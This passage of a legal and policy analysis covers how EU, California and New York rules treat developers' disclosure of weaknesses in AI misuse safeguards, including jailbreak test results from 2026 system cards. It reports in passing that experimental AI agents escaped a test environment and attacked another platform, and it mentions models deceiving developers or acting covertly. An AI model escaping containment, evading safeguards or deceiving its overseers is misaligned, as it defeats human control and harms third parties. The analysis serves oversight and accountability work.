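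The clause on limitations in point (2) would require the developer to write that the filter checks each conversation separately and that the monitoring misses people who have enough unconnected accounts, since both are limitations of the safeguards.

It is less clear whether the developer would have to mention here that it tested only in English, because that is a limitation of the test rather than of the safeguard. It must still describe the test under point (1), and an attentive official could infer the gap from that description. California's July 2025 draft, by contrast, covered only the limitations of assessments.

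### What the AI Office receives, and when

Measure 7.7 requires the developer to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The developer may redact only what national security laws require it to.

The deadline has one exception. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification under Measure 7.2 but not the material under Measure 7.3. The AI Office might therefore not read about the safeguards' limitations until three weeks after people start using the model.

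The AI Office can also check the developer's account against outside evaluations. Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If an outside team broke the filter and the developer didn't mention it, the AI Office could easily spot the omission.

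### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories remove anything that would undermine the safeguards, and may protect sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

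The developer in the example could write that it assessed the biological risk, found it acceptable, and uses trained refusals, a filter and account monitoring. This summary describes both the results and the safeguards at a high level, and it amounts to an adequacy statement.

One could argue from the code's text that such a summary is too thin. Under the code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so the high-level descriptions are the minimum a summary must contain. And if a report has a passage on limitations, its summary should arguably reflect that passage. But Measure 7.3 mentions "limitations" and Measure 10.2 does not, and "high-level" suggests that the summary was meant to be brief. The developer would probably win this dispute.

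The necessity condition gives critics a better argument. If companies that synthesise DNA knew that a model's safeguards were weak in one area of biology, they could screen related orders more carefully, so publishing the weakness would help mitigate the risk. But the measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the developer makes the first judgement.

It is unclear whether any developer had published a summary under Measure 10.2 by December 2026. The measure sets no format and creates no public register, and a developer may well regard the system card it already publishes as its summary.

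There is also little evidence so far that the code has made developers more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave signatories an average of 11.2 points more than non-signatories. But it judged that the code had had minimal effect, because the EU was not yet enforcing penalties and the code appeared after scoring had begun. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

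Businesses that build products on a model are entitled to documentation, with any necessary clarifications, within 14 days of a request under the code's transparency chapter, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the standard form covers matters such as licensing, training data and energy use, and has no category for misuse safeguards.

Measure 3.5 generally requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The public may therefore learn from an evaluator about a weakness that the developer had already described to the AI Office in confidence.

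### Whether confidentiality is justified

The main argument for confidentiality is that it lets developers be specific. If the developer in the example tells the AI Office exactly how testers kept their accounts from being linked, officials can check those details, but publishing them would give attackers instructions. A developer that expects customers, rivals and other governments to read its report also has reasons to write less. The AI Act's confidentiality rules, in Article 78, apply to what signatories send to the AI Office.

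The AI Office can also use the information in ways the public cannot. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand more information, obtain access to a model and have it recalled. Because the AI Office receives reports from several developers, it may also notice if two rely on the same weak method.

All this depends on the AI Office having enough capable staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter praised the existing staff in a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces alongside the code. But they wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the act to 200. They also wrote that constant urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of following developments at the frontier. The AI Office may have grown since, but whatever its size, outsiders cannot check whether it noticed a weakness in a confidential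 report or asked about it.

The security argument is no stronger here than it was against California's July draft, because Measure 10.2 also lets developers remove details that would undermine their safeguards. Security is a good reason to leave working jailbreaks and raw test outputs out of public documents, but not to publish a favourable conclusion without describing the general kinds of weakness in the safeguards.

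### How the wording changed between drafts

Earlier drafts of the code would have given the public more information. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). According to the notes in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the second draft required developers to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, or equivalent documents, which the notes describe as already common practice in the industry. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess and mitigate risk. The drafters made this change "to better align with the AI Act".

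Their stated reason was legal authority, not security. A code meant to help companies comply with the act cannot easily create duties to the public that the act lacks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* makes a similar point about the code's transparency chapter, which only encourages publication.

The table compares the third draft with the final code.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
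|---|---|---|
| Limitations of safeguards, to the AI Office | Explain the limitations of all mitigations of systemic risk | Describe the limitations of safety mitigations; no such duty for measures against theft of the model |
| Limitations of the risk assessment, to the AI Office | Explain limitations and uncertainties, including those of the test methods | No separate duty, but the report must describe the tests and the safety margin |
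| Risk with and without safeguards, to the AI Office | Compare "as appropriate" | Compare, with no such qualification |
| What the public gets, where necessary | Assessment methods and results, a summary of the reasons for release, and the safeguards | High-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards |
| What developers may remove before publication | Details that would substantially increase risk, and commercial information if the harm from publishing it is disproportionate to the benefit to society | Details that would undermine safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

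The second row matters most for known limits. Under the March text, the developer in the example would have had to explain that it tested only in English and how uncertain this made its results. Under the final text, the AI Office may have to infer this from a description of the test.

The final July code also provides for less public disclosure than the March draft. Neither version required developers to publish limitations as such, but the March draft envisaged a public description of the assessment methods, detailed enough to establish their rigour. A careful reader could have learned from that description which languages the tests covered. The final code requires developers to publish only a high-level account of the results.

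The final code is stronger on one point, the requirement to compare risk with and without safeguards. The March draft had weakened it because some respondents pointed out that developers cannot always remove a safeguard for testing, such as one built into the model's early training.

### What signing commits a developer to

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the voluntary code is an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

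Article 55 of the act sets out the duties for the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating models to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assessing and mitigating those risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. None of these expressly requires a developer to describe the limitations of its safeguards. The code adds that requirement as part of one accepted way to carry out the four duties.

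Sources differ on how much protection signing the code gives. CSET and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article, both write that adherence creates a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators will assume a signatory complies with the act. But the preamble to the European Commission's third draft stated that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The two positions are compatible if the Commission can rebut the presumption. In either case, a signatory that left a known jailbreak out of its Model Report would not be adhering to the code, so it could hardly rely on its signature.

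Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It noted separately that xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list doesn't break down the other signatures by chapter, and the safety chapter is optional for signatories that have no model with systemic risk, which may include some of the smaller companies. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

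The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects developers that haven't signed the code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance with the act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code. A thorough gap analysis would cover Measure 7.3, so the developer would have to state whether it describes the limitations of its safeguards. But the Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example, and a non-signatory could argue that Article 55 doesn't require it to describe those limitations.

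The AI Office could still ask developers that have not signed the code about the limits of their safeguards. According to the FAQ, they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the office will know less about how they comply. A direct question about known jailbreaks might produce more detail than a signatory's brief passage on limitations.

Signatories may also withdraw at any time, according to the FAQ. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, so a company could decline to sign a version with a stricter clause on limitations.

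Breaches of the act can lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines than other companies. Because the fines are for breaches of the act, a vague passage on limitations would not automatically lead to a fine. It would weaken the signatory's claim to have complied, and the AI Office could ask for more detail.

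The investigations Stanciuc describes concern AI agents that hacked other companies, not the contents of a Model Report. If the AI Office challenged a developer for describing its safeguards' limitations vaguely, the exchange would probably be confidential, and outsiders might not learn of it unless the AI Office fined the developer.

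## Whether silence about a known weakness can be a misleading statement

California and New York both forbid developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk. A developer probably doesn't break this rule by saying nothing about a known weakness in a safeguard, but it might if it calls its safeguards sound and leaves the weakness out, depending on how serious the weakness is and how firm the claim is. As of December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted either state's rule, so these conclusions rest on the wording of the laws and on comparisons with older law.

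### What the clauses prohibit

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

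Neither law limits the clause to the framework or the transparency report, so a statement in a blog post, an interview or testimony to legislators can violate it. But the statement must concern catastrophic risk, so a false claim about how well a filter stops ordinary phishing would not violate the clause.

A statement can mislead even if every word is true. The developer of the hypothetical filter could truthfully write that it "blocked 99% of harmful requests in testing", but a reader who doesn't know how limited the test was may think the filter is much stronger than it is.

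The falsehood or misleading effect must also be material, a word that neither law defines. In securities law, an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the total mix of information. Applying that test to the state laws would require replacing the investor, perhaps with an official or a member of the public who wants to know how dangerous a model is. That person would probably not care about a way around the safeguards that works once in ten thousand attempts, but would care about one that reliably gets the model to help with a biological weapon.

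The exception covers a developer's statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. An executive who sincerely believes that nobody can beat the filter, but never had it tested, is acting in good faith but not reasonably. A merely careless statement can violate the state laws because, unlike securities fraud law, they don't require proof that the defendant meant to deceive or was reckless. Courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, though neither law settles the point.

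Internal test records matter because they can show what a developer knew. If a red-team report from the week before release describes an unfixed jailbreak, the developer will struggle to defend a claim that it knew of no serious weaknesses. A developer might deliberately avoid looking for weaknesses, but a confident claim with no testing behind it would hardly be reasonable. Ignorance is therefore a good defence only for developers that claim little about their safeguards.

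### Penalties and who can enforce them

Only the state attorneys general can seek penalties for misleading statements. In California, the penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. In the text the New York State Senate publishes, New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York act creates no private right of action, so a customer or a victim of misuse cannot sue under it. The act is not yet in force.

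These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Neither state law explains how to count violations, so a developer that repeats one misleading sentence in five system cards may have committed one violation or five. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry a developer more than the penalty.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk in these acts also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses cover only large ones.

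An attorney general also has to find out that a statement was misleading, which is difficult when only the developer's staff know about the weakness. SB 53 helps by prohibiting developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report internally and anonymously. The tester who found the jailbreak may well be one of these employees. New York's act has no such protection of its own.

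### Omissions and half-truths in securities law

US securities law distinguishes a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject, from a half-truth, where its statement misleads because of what it leaves out. Securities cases don't bind a court reading SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but they deal with the same problem.

The leading case on omissions is *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2024. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a high-sulphur fuel oil that new international shipping rules were about to make much less useful. Its public filings did not discuss the rules. When the company later announced a fall in storage contracts, its share price dropped by about 41% and an investor sued. A separate regulation required companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their business, and the investor argued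 that Macquarie had breached it by staying silent, and that this was enough to support a fraud claim.

The Court unanimously disagreed. The anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), prohibits untrue statements and the omission of facts needed to keep a company's statements from being misleading. A plaintiff must therefore identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake, who tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert but not if he says nothing.

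By analogy, even if SB 53's duty to summarise "results" covers a failed safeguard test, a developer that leaves the failure out has not automatically made a misleading statement. This matters less than it did in *Macquarie*, where the investor could not sue under the disclosure regulation itself. California's Attorney General can seek the same $1 million penalty for a report that doesn't comply with the act as for a misleading statement. If the reporting duty doesn't cover the failure, the false-statement clause is unlikely to require the developer to disclose it.

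A half-truth about security can lead to a lawsuit, as the SolarWinds case shows. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020, it became public that hackers linked to Russia had used a corrupted update to break into many of its customers' systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued the company and its head of information security in 2023. Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong password rules and strict limits on access. The SEC alleged that employees knew the company's actual practices were much worse.

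In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement go ahead. He found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was materially misleading about passwords and access. It made no difference that the company had written the statement mainly for customers, since investors could read it too. He dismissed the claims over blog posts and press releases that praised the company's security in general terms, because he considered them puffery, meaning talk too vague for anyone to rely on.

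The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, before any trial, and cannot bring it again. It said the dismissal did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether SolarWinds had misled anyone, so the 2024 ruling shows only that such a claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

Unlike the federal rule, the state laws forbid misleading statements without mentioning omitted facts, which makes pure silence even harder to punish. New York's legislators removed the word "omissions", which was in the version they had passed in 2025. But SB 53 must be read liberally, and California's consumer law can treat silence as deception where a business had a duty to disclose. A California court that followed that consumer law instead of *Macquarie* might be tougher on a developer that left a failed test out of its summary of results.

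### Three sentences about the same weakness

Suppose that a week before release, red-teamers find that requests in one little-used language almost always get past both the hypothetical filter and the model's own refusals. The developer hasn't fixed this flaw when it publishes its transparency report.

A developer could leave safeguards out of the report entirely, and that omission alone is probably not a misleading statement. But a large frontier developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. If it writes that the risk of biological misuse is low, readers will assume it knows of no easy way to get the model to help with such misuse. If it does know of one, the summary may be a half-truth. A smaller frontier developer can more easily stay completely silent, because it has to publish only basic facts about the model.

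A developer that knows of a weakness could instead write "our safeguards are adequate". This is a statement about managing catastrophic risk, and the weakness is plainly relevant to it. The developer would answer that adequacy is a matter of opinion, and that its opinion was sincere. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar defence in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a company's stated belief that its contracts were legal. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. A reasonable reader doesn't, however, expect every known fact to support the opinion.

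On that approach, the answer depends largely on the developer's other safeguards. If account monitoring catches nearly everyone who uses the little-used language to ask about pathogens, the developer has weighed the weakness and has a reason for its conclusion, so the sentence is uninformative but probably lawful. If nothing else catches them, the developer knows that its protection fails against anyone who tries the right language. "Adequate" is then very likely misleading, and it would be hard to call the statement reasonable. The developer could still argue that the word is puffery, but that argument is weaker for a legally required report on catastrophic risk than for an advertisement.

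The third possibility is "our safeguards reduce but do not remove the risk". This is true of every safeguard, so it is very hard to challenge. The best objection is that it presents a known failure as a general possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument against Facebook, which had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that they already had. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in 2024 without a ruling. By the appeals court's reasoning, "some users may find ways around our filters" is riskier than "reduce but do not remove", because "may" suggests that nobody has found one yet. The *SolarWinds* judge was more lenient and accepted the company's fairly general warnings to investors because they plainly stated the danger of a serious attack.

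### Whether the rule rewards vague wording

Liability for misleading statements does, to some extent, encourage developers to be vague. If a developer's lawyer objects to "our safeguards are adequate", the developer can remove most of the legal risk either by describing the known weakness or by saying only that the safeguards "reduce but do not remove" the risk of misuse. Describing the weakness is the only option that informs readers, but it might also alarm customers or prompt a regulator to act, and each detail gives critics another claim to check. A cautious lawyer with no other considerations would therefore choose the vague wording.

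Developers also want customers and governments to trust their models. A company that wants to make a strong claim can protect itself by publishing the unfavorable findings beside it. OpenAI did this in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released in February 2026, the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking one layer of the model's safeguards, an AI monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI wrote that these were no reason to hold back the release and that it would fix them. The UK AI Security Institute also took about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when given up to 200 tries at each.

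The same document concludes that the risk from undiscovered universal jailbreaks is "sufficiently minimized". That would be close to an adequacy statement if the document didn't also include the test results. Because it does, a reader can disagree with OpenAI's judgement but can hardly accuse it of concealment. The conclusion mentions only "previously unknown" jailbreaks, so someone who read only that passage might think no known ones remained. But a court would probably read the document as a whole, which would help OpenAI.

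The false-statement clause therefore gives developers a reason to disclose a known weakness if they want to sound confident about their safeguards, but not if they are content to sound vague.

### Withholding a weakness through redaction

Both laws let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

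A developer could clearly withhold the wording that gets past the invented filter, because publishing it would endanger the public. Withholding the existence of a language gap is harder to justify. Hiding a general admission is probably not "necessary", since attackers would learn little from it, though hiding the name of the language might be. Trade secret protection covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, so embarrassment alone would not be enough. A developer could argue more plausibly that describing the weakness would reveal how its filter works.

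Readers can still learn something from a proper redaction. If a developer writes that it has removed "a method of getting around our biology filter, because publishing it would help attackers", readers know that such a method exists. A developer that wrote only "security-sensitive information removed" would tell them much less, and could defend this only if a fuller description would itself be dangerous. The redaction clauses also contain no exception to the ban on misleading statements, so a published claim that the safeguards are fully effective can still be misleading if the developer has redacted the proof that they are not.

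The bigger problem is that the redaction clause covers only what a developer has put in the document. If the law doesn't require the developer to mention a weakness, it can leave the weakness out of the first draft without showing a redaction, justifying the omission or keeping a record under this clause. Disclosing the weakness and then redacting it attracts more questions than leaving it out.

The five-year rule mainly helps investigators. EU signatories must send the unredacted version to the AI Office, but neither law requires developers to send it to the state, so an attorney general has to ask for it. If a model's safeguards failed badly in 2029, the redacted passages of its 2026 report could show what the developer had known.

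### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute was about a passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework calls for safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research once it reaches High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had treated the model as High without putting these safeguards in place.

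OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy. The system card had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and given this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The system card partly supports this point, stating that OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

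The dispute is about safeguards against the model's own behaviour, not against misuse, but it shows how two duties in SB 53 differ. The good-faith exception covers statements about complying with a framework, but not the duty to comply. If the Attorney General alleged a misleading statement, OpenAI could defend itself by showing that its reading of the framework was honest and reasonable. It would help that OpenAI had published that reading and disclosed the lack of good tests. If he alleged a breach of the framework, OpenAI would need to persuade a court that its reading was correct.

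The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action on the allegation appears to have followed by early December 2026.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more breaches, this time because it had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to meet SB 53, promises to give each new model a tier from one to three in four risk categories. Two of these, cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, directly concern misuse. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and pointed to the assessments it had published under its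 Preparedness Framework.

A missing tier is close to a pure omission, so the false-statement clause would be poorly suited to challenging it. If the framework does promise the tiers, alleging a breach of the framework would be much simpler. However, the false-statement clause does apply to OpenAI's assurance that it complies, because that is a statement about compliance.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

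In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its assurances about safety, but apparently did not rely mainly on SB 53. The case followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by experimental OpenAI agents that had got out of a test environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September. At the time, his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

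The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its own policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. This allegation resembles the surviving part of the *SolarWinds* case, in which a company's public account of its security conflicted with what its staff allegedly knew.

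Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and said the company had engaged constructively with the state. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even a state with subpoena powers may struggle to establish what a developer knew about its safeguards.

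The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law may well be stronger than SB 53 against misleading statements about misuse safeguards. It prohibits business practices that are likely to deceive the public, and a claim under it doesn't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It also lets a court order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty. A violation of SB 53 could still support an unfair competition claim, because a practice that breaks another statute can count as unfair competition.

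## What the reports published in 2026 say about the limits of safeguards

In their 2026 reports, Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted that people could still get past their safeguards. Some admissions were precise, such as a count of jailbreaks that OpenAI had yet to fix, while others were general enough to be true of any safeguard. Much of the detail went beyond what the state laws require, and both companies had begun publishing such detail before SB 53 existed.

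Anthropic and OpenAI are a favourable sample, because their frameworks ranked first and second among those of the twelve developers that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

### Five questions about three models

The table uses five questions to compare Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) and OpenAI's publications on GPT-6 Astra, a later and much more capable model.

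| Question | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer name an unresolved weakness? | In general terms: jailbreaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible" | Yes: six universal jailbreaks of one layer, which it planned to fix | Indirectly: the model failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests |
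| Does it give test results with numbers? | Yes, including how often the filters catch harmful cyber requests | Yes: one outside jailbreak worked on 77.8% of forbidden cyber requests | Yes: 91.5% of requests refused, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Does it state testers' access, time and effort? | For biology capability tests, yes: a version without safeguards, and 16 hours for one exercise | Yes: 1,375 hours of red-teaming, and about ten hours for the UK AI Security Institute | It describes the jailbreak testing as "rigorous", "internal and external" |
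| Does it say what the safeguards do not cover? | Yes: anyone may use the model to find flaws in source code, and vetted users of Mythos 5.1 face fewer blocks | Yes: vetted security professionals get wider access | It says that accounts assessed as higher risk get stricter treatment |
| Does it end in an adequacy statement, and on what grounds? | Chemical and biological risk is "low, but still not negligible", given a list of protections | Risk from undiscovered universal jailbreaks is "sufficiently minimized", given the test results | The model is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, given offline tests and jailbreak testing |

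Anthropic's phrase "not impossible" avoids claiming perfect protection but doesn't identify where the protection is weak. Anthropic had used almost the same words in its June card for Claude Fable 5. Between the two cards, a jailbreak led the company to suspend Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. It then added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. A reader who compared only the two sentences would not learn about the jailbreak, the suspension or the new classifier.

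Other passages in the September card are more useful because they describe weaknesses in the innermost layer of protection, the model's own behaviour. Anthropic reports that the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. It also went along with misuse, and accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that builds on the model without similar instructions presumably gets less protection from this layer.

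In one of the most specific admissions, Anthropic notes that the filters on a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, miss some of the requests they should catch. The note appears in a chart of how often Anthropic's filters block attempts to find flaws in compiled programs, a technique more common among attackers.

Anthropic also writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. The term comes from a scale that Anthropic proposed in 2026 because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has four axes, the first of which is how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker. Readers can't tell from this sentence whether Anthropic knew of less severe jailbreaks, and those who don't know the scale could easily think there were none.

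Developers and their critics can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, the incident gave it no known limit to report.

### What the published numbers measure

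Fable 5.1's filters flagged essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's test of cyber coverage. Anthropic describes the test as fully saturated, meaning that the filters have reached the maximum score. The test can therefore no longer show where the filters are weak.

With safeguards off, the model underlying Fable 5.1 wrote working exploits for a test version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. When one of Fable 5.1's filters flags a request, it usually sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because the filters fired consistently throughout Anthropic's cyber capability tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

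The capability tests support the claim of no extra help for people who ask openly, as the testers did. For someone who disguises the request, the claim holds only if the filters are hard to evade. Anthropic addresses that in a separate section on robustness, which covers internal and external attempts to break the safeguards. Quoted without that section, the claim would sound much stronger than the capability tests can justify.

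In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, its main figure for GPT-6 Astra was a refusal rate of 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

The difference between the two models would matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would get at least one request past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals 99.5% of the time, and past Astra's about 59% of the time. Both figures leave out the classifiers and account monitoring around the model, so neither estimates residual misuse risk. OpenAI presents Astra's 91.5% refusal rate as a result of its work on the model layer.

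The figure also supports only a comparison, since "significantly more robust" means more robust than the previous model. Readers still have to decide whether that is good enough for a model that is also better at hacking. Before the release, OpenAI had described adequacy only as an aim, writing that it was scaling up tests of its safeguards so that they would be "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities".

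### Coverage, and how quickly a description goes out of date

In its September card, Anthropic states the limits of its filters most clearly when describing what they deliberately allow. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. It acknowledges that this restriction blocks some legitimate work, and that Fable 5.1's filters still stop more harmless requests than those on Opus 5.

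Allowing a use is a policy choice, not a safeguard failure, but it matters just as much when estimating the remaining risk. Attackers who target open-source software also have its source code.

What safeguards cover can change between reports. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless work, and the filters still blocked requests in dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. The cut may not have weakened protection much, since most of the requests blocked before may have been harmless.

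The August change to Claude Fable 5's filters makes the Fable 5.1 card harder to interpret. On 1 September, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 had "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5", which could mean either the June filters or the looser August ones.

The card's conclusion that the risk of biological misuse is low has a similar problem, because it depends mostly on the safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Without safeguards, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The safeguards Anthropic lists are real-time classifiers, controls on who gets exemptions, a bug bounty with threat intelligence, a rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model.

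"Low, but still not negligible" is more candid than "adequate" because it makes clear that some risk remains. Anthropic refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. That report, published in redacted form in August, covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July, about three weeks before the news that Anthropic had loosened the biology filters. Unless Anthropic anticipated the change in the report, its published reasons concern the earlier, stricter filters.

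The *Risk Report* has a good example of how to disclose limits, but it concerns models acting against their developer's intentions rather than misuse. In that part of the report, a section headed "Limitations" lists four ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic launched its next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), credits "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" with allowing the company to offer Fable to everyone. Taken alone, this is a statement that the safeguards are adequate for general release.

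The system card gives more evidence, including results from exercises in which teams had 16 hours to solve a biological problem with the model's help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second, higher threshold for biological risk, but asked what result would have reached it. Without an answer, readers can see that the scores rose moderately but cannot tell how close they came to changing Anthropic's decision.

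### What the law required, and what the developers volunteered

SB 53 required Anthropic to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The September card covers all three. It gives findings on chemical and biological weapons, explains that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and describes how outside testers receive versions of the model with or without its training to refuse harmful requests. "Low, but still not negligible" is the kind of result the law requires a developer to summarise.

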